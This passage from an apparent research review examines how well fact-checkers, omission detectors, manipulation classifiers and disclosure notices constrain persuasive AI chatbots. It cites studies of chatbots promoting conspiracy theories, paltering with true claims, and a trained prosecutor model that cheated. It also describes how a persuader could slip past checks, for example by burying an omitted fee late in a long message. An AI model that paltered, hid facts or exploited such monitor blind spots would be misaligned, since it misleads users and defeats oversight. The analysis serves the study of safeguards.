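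A developer might instead abandon the list and ask an auditor model one general question, such as whether the message treats the customer fairly. Wang and Huang reply to a similar proposal that a single score carries too little information to control so many qualities. Their reply seems too quick, because their own mathematics also represents the developer's true objective as a single number. An auditor that estimated this number accurately would be enough. The difficulty is accuracy, since an auditor that has never seen the terms of the account can't object when the message leaves out a fee, however general the question.

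### Several checks at once

Combining checks is probably the most practical reply, because one check may catch what another misses. Suppose that a fact-checker flags overstated evidence half the time, as in the worked example, and that a tactic classifier independently does the same. The chance that at least one of them flags it is

1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75

With a penalty of 0.3 whenever either check raises a flag, the value of overstated evidence falls from 0.05 to −0.025, so two mediocre checks are enough to remove the gain from overstating, without a larger penalty. If each check also has a 2 per cent chance of flagging the honest argument, the value of that argument falls only from 0.174 to about 0.168. The benefit of using two checks will be smaller if both tend to miss the same messages, which is likely if they rely on the same language model.

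The same calculation for omission gives 1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) = 0. The savings message leaves out the fee, so a fact-checker has nothing to verify and an ordinary tactic classifier has nothing to label. A notice that the chatbot wants to sell an account doesn't mention the fee either. Adding more checks of these kinds would leave the value of omission at 0.15.

Wang and Huang allow that a quality the evaluation doesn't cover may improve along with one it does, if the same effort serves both. For example, a chatbot that has to support its claims might consult the bank's official summary of the account and repeat the fee along with the interest rate. But verification can also encourage the chatbot to leave information out, because a claim it never makes can't fail the check.

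The bank could check directly for omissions by comparing each savings message with a reference set of required facts. If software then caught a missing fee 80 per cent of the time, leaving the fee out would be worth 0.15 − 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.09. This works well for standard products, where most customers need the same few facts. But the reference set is still a fixed list, and the bank might not think to include that the offer reopens every month.

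Disclosure and verification together can also protect customers in a way that neither does alone. A customer who knows that the chatbot is trying to sell her an account may ask whether it has fees. A fact-checker can test the answer, so the chatbot can't safely deny a fee that exists. This only protects customers who ask the right questions. Someone who has never had a savings account with a withdrawal fee may not think to ask about one, and hardly anyone would ask whether an offer that closes on Friday will open again next month.

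## How far true statements alone can mislead

All three kinds of check can miss a withheld fact, so it matters how far a persuader can move people towards a false belief using only true statements. Costello and colleagues tested this with chatbots that promoted or debunked conspiracy theories.

Their first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that had lost nearly all its safeguards. In the next, 814 people talked to the standard version, which the researchers also allowed to invent evidence. Its safeguards made almost no difference. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, it tried in 97 per cent of conversations, and belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points.

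In a third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence. They told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments and to aim for both accuracy and persuasion. Claims in the table count as false if an automatic fact-checker scored them below 40 out of 100.

| Measure | Standard GPT-4o | GPT-4o told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| False claims when promoting a theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |
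| False claims when debunking it | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Rise in belief after promotion | 11.9 points | 4.55 points |
| Fall in belief after debunking | 12.9 points | 10.98 points |

The instruction reduced the effect of promoting a theory by more than 60 per cent, while the small drop in the effect of debunking was not statistically significant. The debunking chatbot had made few false claims, so the instruction had few to remove. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to verify claims, because the researchers never told the model which theories were false.

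Costello and colleagues label the result exploratory because they didn't register the third experiment in advance. They also recruited separate samples for the two experiments, rather than randomly assigning people to a chatbot with or without the instruction. The third sample was about 11 years younger on average, although age didn't predict who was easier to persuade. The gap between 11.9 and 4.55 points is probably too large for differences between the samples to explain.

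### Refusals and weaker arguments

The effect fell for two reasons. The accurate chatbot didn't promote the theory in 14.8 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to. Costello and colleagues read 60 of these and found that the model often began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, the chatbot argued for the theory, but its effect was 64 per cent of the standard model's.

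A rough calculation shows how much each reason contributed. If x is the average rise in belief when the chatbot did as it was told, then

0.852x − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55

which gives x ≈ 7.8. So restricting the model to accurate arguments took the effect from 11.9 to about 7.8 points, and the refusals took it the rest of the way to 4.55. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to refusals, but on these figures refusals account for a little under half.

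A filter that blocks false claims doesn't make a persuader change sides. GPT-4o did so because of how OpenAI had trained it, and other models may not. In a fourth experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 promoted the theory in only 21.4 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief in it fell by 14.0 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 nearly always complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

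The 64 per cent figure is therefore a better guess than the overall 38 per cent at what would survive a perfect fact-checker if the persuader never refused. It could be too high, because GPT-4o probably refused most often where it could find the least true evidence, which would leave the theories that are easier to support with such evidence in the sample. It could also be too low, because nobody had trained GPT-4o to mislead people with true claims, and a model with practice might be better at it.

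### Accurate claims for a false conclusion

Since 5.9 per cent of the claims were still false, those claims might have caused most of the rise in belief. To check this, Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy in each experiment. When they had told the model to be accurate, belief in the theory rose by 5.12 points in these conversations, slightly more than the overall average. Without that instruction, the rises were not far below the overall averages: 10.7 points against 13.6 for the model without its safeguards, and 11.5 against 11.9 for the standard one.

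These comparisons aren't randomised, so the most accurate conversations may have been about the conspiracy theories with the most true evidence in their favour. But results from the newer models also give little sign that persuasion depends on the number of lies. False claims made up 40.7 per cent of Claude's case for the theories and 88.6 per cent of Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief more.

Costello and colleagues distinguish whether each claim in an argument is true (local truth) from whether its conclusion is true (global truth). A verification rule enforces only local truth. They think the accurate chatbot paltered by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context, and placing true claims side by side so that they implied something false. They infer this from the accuracy scores and the changes in belief, not from a count of misleading passages.

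The experiment is good evidence of leftover manipulation, since people still moved towards theories that were overwhelmingly false after the model had stopped making most of its false claims. It can't show displacement, because no model was trained against a check, so none was rewarded for finding true claims that misled people better. The standard model's claims were already mostly accurate, and it may have been paltering just as much.

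Paltering may also be harder to undo. After each conversation that promoted a theory, a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims in the transcript. After conversations with the standard model, the rebuttals lowered belief by 15.4 points, to below its starting level. If a conversation contained no false claims, the second chatbot would instead have to work out what the first had left out.

### Ten true facts about a savings account

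Suppose the bank's customer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the Harbour Saver is the best account for her. Ten facts bear on the question, four in the account's favour and six against it.

The strength of a fact as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the fact would be if the account were the best one, divided by how probable it would be if it weren't. Let each favourable fact have a ratio of 2 and each unfavourable fact a ratio of 1/2. If the facts are independent pieces of evidence, the customer should multiply:

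new odds = old odds × the likelihood ratio of each fact she hears

A 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9. If she hears only the four favourable facts, her odds rise to 1/9 × 2⁴ = 16/9, a probability of 64 per cent. If she hears all ten, her odds fall to 1/9 × 2⁴ × (1/2)⁶ = 1/36, a probability of 2.7 per cent.

| Facts the customer hears | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/9 | 10% |
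| Four favourable | 16/9 | 64% |
| Four favourable, two unfavourable | 4/9 | 31% |
| Four favourable, four unfavourable | 1/9 | 10% |
| All ten | 1/36 | 2.7% |

Every statement in every row would pass verification, so any message built from them would get a perfect support score. The third row is perhaps the most worrying for a real customer, because a chatbot that mentions two drawbacks sounds balanced but leaves her more than ten times as confident as the full evidence would.

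The fact-checker still limits how far the bank can mislead her. If the bank could invent six more favourable facts, each as convincing as the real ones, it could raise her estimate to 99 per cent. With only the four true favourable facts, it can raise her estimate to 64 per cent. If one fact had been favourable and nine against, it could have raised her estimate to only 18 per cent.

### People who mislead without lying

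People also palter, and it works well for them. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) had 80 students each negotiate the sale of a piece of land with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial development than for housing, and the students knew that the buyer's firm built housing. The researchers prompted the students to ask outright whether the buyer planned commercial development.

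The buyer always did. Some buyers admitted it, some denied it, and others avoided the question with true statements such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

| Buyer's reply | Sellers who expected commercial development | Average lowest price they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Paltering | 8% | $46.5 million |
| A lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

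The differences between paltering and lying were not statistically significant. The sellers accepted a reply that didn't answer their question, even though their cash bonus depended on the price. They trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until the researchers revealed the buyer's real plans, and then trust in the palterers fell nearly as far as trust in the liars. The experiment was small and the buyers followed a script, but the effects on beliefs and prices were very large.

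Many people also find paltering easier to justify than lying. In another experiment, Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Some participants could either admit the problem or lie, while others could either admit it or make a true but evasive remark about how smoothly the car drove. In the first group, 55 per cent chose the lie, which gave them an 80 per cent chance of a bonus. In the second, 71 per cent chose the evasive remark, even though it gave them only a 60 per cent chance.

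Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives, of whom 52 per cent said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and 21 per cent said they lied. The survey deserves more caution than the experiments because researchers have questioned data in other papers by one co-author, Francesca Gino, and three of her co-authors state that she was involved in collecting data for the survey but not for the experiments. The fourth says he doesn't know. Their statements appear in Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a public record of who collected the paper's data.

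Misleading content without outright lies can also do more damage across a population than outright lies, because more people see it. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) combined experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourcing and machine learning to estimate the effects of 13,206 links about vaccines. According to CIDRAP's news report *Study*, sceptical links that fact-checkers had not flagged lowered people's intention to get a COVID vaccine by 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, while links flagged as misinformation lowered it by only 0.05 points. The flagged links did more harm per view, but far fewer people viewed them.

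One typical unflagged story was about a healthy young person who died after being vaccinated. Among millions of vaccinated people, some will die soon afterwards even if the vaccine is harmless, so the story is weak evidence against the vaccine. Readers who don't consider how many people were vaccinated will take it as strong evidence. The savings example is slightly different, because the customer weighed each fact correctly and was misled only by which facts were selected.

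Some unflagged posts may have been false, since nobody checks every post, and many of the publishers probably didn't intend to put anyone off vaccination. The result is therefore only partly about paltering, which means deliberately misleading people with true statements. It still suggests that a check on falsehoods can miss most of the harm if the misleading messages that pass it reach many more people than the falsehoods it catches.

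### What buyers can infer from silence

The customer's one mistake in the savings example is to treat the four favourable facts as if she had come across them by chance, when the bank chose them. Two economists showed in 1981 that buyers who avoid this mistake can, in the right conditions, force a seller to disclose everything.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxed apples who can stay silent about the number in a box but can't lie about it. Buyers can see that the box holds up to 100. A seller with 100 apples will say so, because buyers will then pay more, so silence means 99 at most. But then a seller with 99 also gains by saying so, and the same reasoning applies to every lower number. Buyers therefore take silence to mean an empty box. They also take "at least six apples" to mean exactly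 six, because a seller with seven would have said seven.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who may withhold any of several facts about a product but can't misreport them. Suspicious buyers assume that whatever he withholds is bad, so he does best to disclose everything that bears on their decision. A customer who heard only four facts but knew that the bank had ten would assume that the other six were unfavourable, and would reach 2.7 per cent by herself.

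This is a serious reply to the worry about paltering. If it held for chatbots, verifying claims would be enough, because leaving out the fee would cost the bank more customers than stating it. But the argument needs all of these conditions:

- The seller can't lie, and buyers can check its claims at no cost.
- Buyers know what kind of information the seller has.
- It costs nothing to state a fact or to take it in.
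- Buyers agree on which facts are good news, and assume the worst about anything the seller leaves out.

Automatic verification is an imperfect attempt to supply the first of these. Milgrom's proof also has a stronger requirement, which no claim checker can meet. He points out that the buyer must be able to verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know".

Customers often don't know what information a seller has. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that full disclosure no longer occurs when listeners are unsure whether the speaker is informed. A bank knows its own fees, but a customer who has never heard of withdrawal fees can't infer anything from a message that omits them.

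Buyers also have limited attention. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a certain number of facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports that many of the most favourable ones. Suppose the customer has time for four facts out of ten and knows that the bank will pick the four most favourable. If she hears four good facts, she can infer only that at least four of the ten are good. With the likelihood ratios above, the chance of this is 98 per cent if the account is the best one and 44 per cent if it isn't. She should therefore raise her probability that the account is the best one from 10 per cent to about 20, not to 64.

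That is a big improvement, but still far above the 2.7 per cent that all ten facts support. Her estimate would be right on average across many banks, but too generous to banks with poor accounts.

Real listeners are rarely this suspicious. In Rogers and colleagues' study, sellers asked a direct question, got an evasive answer, and mostly believed what the buyer wanted them to believe. In Costello and colleagues' first two experiments, people rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories and the one that debunked them as about equally unbiased. Telling people in a label that software had verified every claim might even make them less suspicious, if they took this to mean that the message was fair.

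A regulator could bring the market for savings accounts closer to the economists' conditions by requiring every bank to fill in the same short form. Customers would easily notice an empty space next to "withdrawal fee", even if they hadn't known that such fees exist. A standard form doesn't suit political arguments. Grossman assumes that all buyers are identical, but voters disagree about whether a given fact about immigration is good news.

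### Software that looks for omissions

If listeners miss what a message leaves out, software might detect the omission. The most careful recent test comes from medicine, where companies sell software that drafts a doctor's notes from a recording of the consultation. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of notes. Each pair contained an accurate note and a copy with a single error, either a missing fact or a false or altered one. They had language models score each note against the consultation transcript.

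The eight versions of the judge scored the flawed note lower 79 to 94 per cent of the time when facts had been added or altered, but 50 to 63 per cent of the time when facts were missing. Chance would give 50 per cent. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among judges didn't produce a usable check. Fox and colleagues suggest that a model asked "is anything missing?" has no text to examine. Doctors in an earlier study they cite caught omissions about as often as other errors.

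The judge detected omissions better when it listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 36.9 per cent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of complete ones. Another caught 24.6 per cent and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent, at about ten times the cost when each consultation had only one note to check.

These judges had a transcript that contained every fact they needed. A checker of persuasive messages has to get its list of facts from somewhere else. For the Harbour Saver, the bank's terms and a record of past offers would be enough. For a political argument, software could have a second model argue the opposite side, verify its claims, and count the true ones as facts that the first message left out. That would at least double the work, and since every message leaves something out, the checker would flag nearly every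 message unless it could also judge which omissions matter.

Without help, models are poor at judging how important a detail is. When Fox and colleagues had two advanced models rate the importance of various medical details, the models' ratings agreed with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.18. With a written rubric, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a different set of details. People would find it as hard to agree on such a rubric for political arguments as on a reference set of facts.

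*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) defines cherry-picking as presenting only the facts that support a narrative while omitting "readily available contradictory information". A checker using this definition has to search for contradictory evidence before it can judge a message. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) tries to detect cherry-picking with a simpler rule, which compares pieces of evidence on the same claim and flags those that point in opposite directions. In its example, one piece of evidence links mass testing to better tracing of infections, while another links it to keeping people away from work unnecessarily. The rule can show that the evidence is mixed, but not that a speaker hid any of it. If it were applied to a persuader's own message, it would flag a message that mentioned both effects and pass one that mentioned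 only the benefit.

Some selective messages contain signs that something is missing. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) describes a German newspaper report of a poll about the public broadcaster ARD. The newspaper reported that only half of respondents called ARD's programmes balanced and that 22 per cent thought they leaned left, but it left out the 19 per cent who thought they leaned conservative. A simple program could detect that the reported shares add up to well under 100 per cent. The savings message contains no such sign of the missing fee.

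Omissions are also common in honest writing. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) used a model to sort omissions in news stories into eight types, such as missing background and missing comparisons. Real news was more likely than misinformation to leave out complexity, who was to blame, or how severe the risks were. A check that penalised every omission would therefore penalise much ordinary journalism.

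A persuader can also justify its selection after the fact. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines explanations of what would have changed an automated decision. A company can pick the explanation it likes, then announce a reasonable-looking criterion that ranks that explanation first. The bank could do the same with its interest rates. The Harbour Saver averages only 4.05 per cent over two years, so the bank could announce that it always reports three-year averages. A rule fixed in advance, such as "always state the current rate", prevents this and takes almost no effort to check.

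A weak detector may still be useful as a penalty in training. Suppose a detector in the invented Old Bailey example caught only 36.9 per cent of omissions, as the better version of Fox and colleagues' detector did with medical notes. A penalty of 0.3 would then reduce the gain from omission from 0.15 to about 0.04. A weak honest argument with a gain of 0.10 would still gain about 0.08 after false alarms, so the prosecutor would do better to use it than to omit evidence. But a prosecutor that could combine the honest argument with omission would still gain by leaving things out, and the developer would have to raise the penalty above 0.41 to stop it.

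Those numbers depend on detection working as well on persuasion as on medical notes, and on the persuader not adapting. Fox and colleagues found that both of their improved methods failed when a fact was missing from its proper place but mentioned elsewhere in the note. A savings chatbot could exploit the same weakness by leaving the fee out of its comparison of accounts and mentioning it once, in passing, near the end of a long message.

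## Whether classifiers can tell manipulation from fair appeals

Classifiers should detect flattery and pressure more easily than omissions, because flattery and pressure appear in the text. Two recent tests of this had very different results.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes DISARM, a chat window that warns people when a chatbot is manipulating them. The researchers first tried to find the manipulation by reading the conversation. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies from a chatbot that was secretly steering people towards harmful choices. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only moderate, at between 0.352 and 0.486. A language model's agreement with them on the same task was barely better than chance, at between 0.010 and 0.106.

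In the Old Bailey experiments, however, human reviewers agreed with the auditor model at a kappa of 0.81. A developer who had read only about these experiments might run a classifier unsupervised, while one who had read only about DISARM might not use one at all.

### Why the two results differ

The courtroom auditor could check the prosecutor's claims against a list of the real evidence, while the DISARM classifier saw only the conversation. If a chatbot tells someone that risky investments usually pay off, a classifier can't tell from the words alone whether the chatbot is following a hidden instruction or giving bad advice in good faith.

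People also agree well about manipulation when they have the facts. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026) presents a benchmark for spotting how speakers distort or withhold information in conversation. Two people who had the full evidence on each of 100 examples agreed with a kappa of 0.782. But the paper didn't measure agreement without the evidence, so we can't tell how much the evidence helped.

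Definitions probably matter as much. Wei and colleagues asked their auditor about one strategy at a time and defined each strategy narrowly. For instance, misrepresentation meant distorting a specific item on the evidence list. It didn't include aggressive conclusions drawn from accurate evidence, or general boasts that the evidence was overwhelming.

The DISARM researchers had to choose among 17 tactics and five hidden incentives, which they took from Shen and colleagues. Some of the tactics overlap. "Most people just go with the premium option" is part of the example for presenting something as the default, but it fits the bandwagon tactic, which appeals to popularity, equally well. When two trained annotators labelled 98 chatbot replies for Shen and colleagues, they chose the same tactic only 55.1 per cent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic similar to kappa, was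 0.47. It rose to 0.80 when they rated how strongly the chatbot pursued its hidden incentive over a whole conversation. They rated only 17 conversations, but this may be easier to judge than the tactic in a single reply.

People labeling independently can agree closely on narrow questions that don't require them to judge whether an appeal is fair. In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), two PhD students read 100 conversations in which someone tried to trick an AI agent. They agreed at 0.91 on when the agent detected the attack, and a language model agreed with them at 0.86. Agreement was slightly lower on whether the agent had falsely claimed to have done something, partly because "I've checked that" can mean rereading the conversation or making a real check.

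*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) falls in between. Two of its authors and a language model each sorted messages from vulnerable users and their AI companions into categories, such as replies that agree with the user's beliefs.

| Study | What people and models judged | Kappa between two people | Kappa between people and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Tactics and hidden incentives in open conversation | 0.35 to 0.49 | 0.01 to 0.11 |
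| *When Chatbots Accommodate* | Types of message in companion chats | 0.66 | 0.59 to 0.70 |
| *What People Choose Not to Say* | Distorted or withheld information, with the evidence | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Wei and colleagues | Forbidden strategies, with the evidence | Not reported | 0.81 |
| *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* | When an agent detected an attack | 0.91 | 0.86 |

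The courtroom figure may also be too high, because the human reviewers saw the auditor's verdicts first. But reviewers do sometimes reject a model's verdicts. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), 247 people checked a model's findings about how AI agents influence each other. They rejected about a third of the findings labelled manipulation, social engineering or commitment, and about a fifth of the rest. For example, the model had counted reframing a finding as manipulation.

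Wei and colleagues ran a small check of the auditor against people, covering 11 strategies in 30 transcripts, and found about 16 disagreements in 330 verdicts. Nearly all of them were about the six most common strategies, where the auditor and people agreed on 91 per cent of 180 verdicts and kappa was 0.78. None of the transcripts came from a prosecutor trained on the outcome-only reward, so nobody checked the auditor against people on the prosecutors that cheated most.

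The evidence list and the narrow definitions probably explain most of the gap between the two studies, and the review procedure probably explains some of it. Nobody has tested these factors by changing one at a time. A simple first step would be to have two people label the Old Bailey transcripts independently, without seeing the auditor's verdicts. The DISARM result came from a pilot that the researchers soon abandoned, so a classifier trained for the task might do better. But if two researchers who know the list of tactics can't agree on the labels, a developer has no reliable labels to train it on.

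The bank should ask its classifier questions that can be checked against records, such as "Did the chatbot give a deadline that the bank has reset before?", rather than "Is this message manipulative?"

### Some tactics are easier to detect than others

Researchers have tested classifiers for propaganda techniques for years, mostly on news. They usually report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of real cases the classifier catches):

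F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*When Agents Persuade* (2026) cites a classifier that scored 0.83 out of 1 at distinguishing propaganda websites' articles from other news. It also cites a 2020 competition to identify specific techniques, in which the winner scored only 0.62. The first task may be easier partly because a classifier can learn the style of particular websites.

The averages hide large differences between techniques. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) gives these F1 scores:

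| Technique | Bulgarian | Polish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Name-calling | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Questioning someone's reputation | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

The Russian scores may be low partly because there were fewer examples, only 37 for attacks on reputation. But *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026) found a similar pattern among language models, which did best on loaded language and name-calling and poorly on clichés, bandwagon appeals and false choices between two options. The models included GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so current models may do better.

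Compliments are also easy to detect. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), models looked for eight tactics in messages between players of the board game Diplomacy, and their labels for compliments and apologies matched experts' labels well. A classifier seems to do best when particular words reveal the tactic, and worse when it has to follow an argument or know the situation. The bank's classifier would therefore probably catch "You're clearly someone who plans ahead" more reliably than the false deadline, which could do the customer more harm.

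Some of these classifiers are already in use. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that highlights 23 persuasion techniques on web pages. Its F1 score was 0.42 with examples weighted equally and 0.24 with techniques weighted equally, which suggests it is worse at the rarer techniques. The tool shows users its confidence and lets them adjust the threshold, which is sensible given these scores.

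Asking for an overall score instead of a named tactic doesn't remove the disagreement. *CogManip* (2026) compared ratings by a model and by people of how manipulative 1,680 conversations were. Some people used a scale from 0 to 120 while the model mostly stayed between 20 and 40, so the researchers first adjusted for each rater's habits. The correlation was then 0.459, which means the model's ratings account for about a fifth of the variation in the human ones. The paper calls this strong evidence of consistency because such a result is extremely unlikely to arise by chance, but with 1,680 conversations even a weak relationship would pass that test.

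### What accurate labels achieved

Smith and colleagues had no working classifier, so they got their labels from the manipulating chatbot itself. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a private plan that named at most one tactic and one hidden incentive, and DISARM turned the plan into a label for the user. This source of perfect answers, called an oracle, let them test what labels would achieve if detection were solved.

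In the study, 488 Americans asked the chatbot for advice on a topic such as overwork or whether to trust companies with their data. About half used an ordinary chat window. After the third reply, the others saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and then tags naming the type of pressure in each reply (emotional, cognitive or social). They could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic, an explanation, and the incentive it might serve.

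People in the ordinary chat window moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. People who saw the labels moved only 3.3 points, or 78 per cent less. They rated their trust in the chatbot's intentions at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 among people in the ordinary window. They still offered no resistance in 40.5 per cent of their messages, and challenged the chatbot's motives in under 5 per cent.

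This large effect is good evidence that people can resist a manipulative chatbot when something points out what it is doing. It is weaker evidence for labelling individual tactics. The notice alone told people that the chatbot could be manipulative, and the experiment had no group that saw only the notice, so random tags might have worked just as well. The oracle also had access only to the tactics the chatbot had planned, and a chatbot that plans to use flattery may write a reply that also appeals to fear.

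A bigger gap is that everyone in the experiment talked to the same manipulative chatbot. If half of them had talked to an honest one and seen a few mistaken labels, the researchers could have measured how much good advice people reject because of those labels. Without that comparison, we don't know whether the labels helped people tell manipulation from honest advice or just made them more suspicious.

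Few people could use an oracle outside the laboratory. A bank could make its own chatbot write down its plans, but a regulator or a browser extension would have only the text.

### Whether manipulative tactics predict changed minds

Flagged tactics were no help in estimating how much influence a chatbot had in Shen and colleagues' 1,035 advice conversations. Three yes-or-no detectors had correlations of between −0.02 and 0.04 with the size of the change in belief, all indistinguishable from zero. A general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was did better, but its correlation was only 0.137.

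One explanation is that the tactics make little difference, as in Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiments. Another is that the detectors are too inaccurate to tell. Suppose that the real presence of a tactic had a correlation of 0.4 with belief change, but that a detector's flags had a correlation of only 0.1 with the real presence of the tactic. If the detector's errors were random, its flags would have a correlation of

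0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04

with belief change. In a sample of 1,035, a correlation has to reach about 0.06 to be statistically significant, so a strong effect would go unnoticed. The result is therefore a good reason not to treat flags as a measure of influence, but a poor reason to think that flattery and fear are harmless.

The chatbot's goal was more informative. People whose chatbot had a harmful hidden incentive had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. Some of the other chatbots also used manipulative tactics, but for a hidden goal meant to benefit the user.

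Shen and colleagues also had four language models read each conversation and predict the person's final belief. The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, far better than the detectors did. However, the best model, GPT-4o, was wrong by 14.3 points on average. Predicting no change for everyone would have given an average error of 15.7 points, and the other three models' errors were about that large or slightly larger. The predictions therefore partly captured whose beliefs would change more, but they estimated the size of the changes poorly.

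### False alarms when most messages are fair

A classifier's usefulness also depends on how rare manipulation is. Suppose that a company's chatbots send 10,000 messages, of which 200 are manipulative. A classifier catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest:

correct flags = 200 × 0.90 = 180

false alarms = 9,800 × 0.05 = 490

The classifier raises 670 flags, of which only 180 (27 per cent) are correct. For 90 per cent to be correct, it could wrongly flag only 20 of the 9,800 fair messages, or about one in 500.

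The same classifier would look much better on a benchmark in which half the messages are manipulative:

| Share of messages that are manipulative | Share of flags that are right | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 67% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 2% | 27% | 0.41 | 0.40 |

A developer who chooses a classifier for its benchmark score may therefore be disappointed by how it performs once customers start using the chatbot. The table also shows why kappas from different studies are hard to compare, since part of any difference may come from how common manipulation was in each sample. The Diplomacy researchers used Gwet's AC1 instead for this reason. Rarity is unlikely to explain a kappa of 0.01, though, because a good classifier would still do much better than chance.

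These assumed error rates are optimistic. In one test in *Unmasking Propaganda*, a model was right about two-thirds of the time, both when a technique was present and when it was absent. At those rates, the same 10,000 messages would produce more than 3,000 false alarms, and only about 4 per cent of the flags would be right.

The company could flag a message only when two classifiers agree. If each had the original error rates and their errors were independent, together they would catch 162 of the manipulative messages and raise about 25 false alarms, so 87 per cent of the flags would be right. But when one language model wrongly flags a charity appeal, another often will too, so the errors probably would not be independent. Salvi and colleagues used a similar rule to label persuasion strategies in product descriptions, counting a strategy only if every model found it, because the models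 generally agreed with each other less than people did.

A person who read only the 670 flagged messages, about one in 15 of the total, would find 180 of the 200 manipulative ones, so a classifier whose flags are usually wrong can still save a lot of work. But if a filter or a training penalty acts on every flag without human review, most of the messages it acts on will be fair.

### Health warnings, charity appeals and ordinary warmth

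False alarms won't fall evenly on fair messages. A classifier is unlikely to flag a table of interest rates, but much more likely to flag a fair message that shares wording with a manipulative one. Suppose that 800 of the 9,800 fair messages are emotional, and that 392 of the 490 false alarms fall on them. The classifier then flags 49 per cent of fair emotional messages and about 1 per cent of the others, although its overall false-alarm rate is 5 per cent.

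The definitions of manipulative tactics make it even harder for a classifier to tell manipulation from fair appeals. Shen and colleagues' list includes telling a vivid, specific story to persuade someone to act, which a charity does when it describes a hungry child. The list also includes highlighting danger to cause fear that biases decisions, and a classifier could easily mistake a doctor's warning about a stroke for this tactic. If the doctor adds that medical guidelines recommend certain pills, the classifier may also flag an appeal to authority. Shen and colleagues treat hidden aims as an important sign of manipulation, but a classifier that looks only for tactics ignores them.

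If a filter acts on the flag, a health chatbot may rewrite "this could cause a stroke" as "there are some risks", and the patient may not realise how serious they are. In training, the damage spreads to messages the model hasn't written yet. In the invented Old Bailey example, an honest argument had a gain of 0.18 and a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the argument were emotional and the classifier flagged it 49 per cent of the time, its value at a penalty of 0.3 would be

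0.18 − 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.033

Omission was worth 0.15, so the penalty would teach the prosecutor to hide evidence in preference to making a fair emotional appeal.

A labelled message still reaches people, but they may discount it. In the DISARM experiment, willingness to act on the chatbot's advice was 3.2 out of 7 among people who saw labels and 4.2 among those who didn't. That was the right response to a manipulative chatbot, but a patient who responded the same way to a fair stroke warning wrongly labelled as manipulative might stop taking his pills. Labels may also make people distrust other AI assistants. By the end of the study, after the researchers had revealed the deception to everyone, belief that AI assistants in general have users' interests at heart had fallen by 0.43 points among people who saw labels and by 0.06 among those who didn't. Smith and colleagues also cite research finding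 that people get used to repeated warnings and stop noticing them, so a charity's donors might learn to ignore even correct labels.

Warmth may be the hardest to judge, because a kind reply and a manipulative one can use the same words. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, the model often missed replies in which a companion chatbot agreed with a user's beliefs. It found 31 per cent of those that one author had identified and 46 per cent of those that the other had, and it usually classed the rest as validation. It also classed some replies that corrected the user as validation. A developer who allowed validation would therefore let through much of the agreement, including agreement with false or dangerous beliefs. Penalising validation instead would reduce the chatbot's reward for some replies that gently told a lonely person they were wrong.

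## What disclosure does to a chatbot's influence

Unlike a classifier, a notice can't raise false alarms, because the bank would show it to every customer. But the notice only helps if people treat the conversation differently after reading it.

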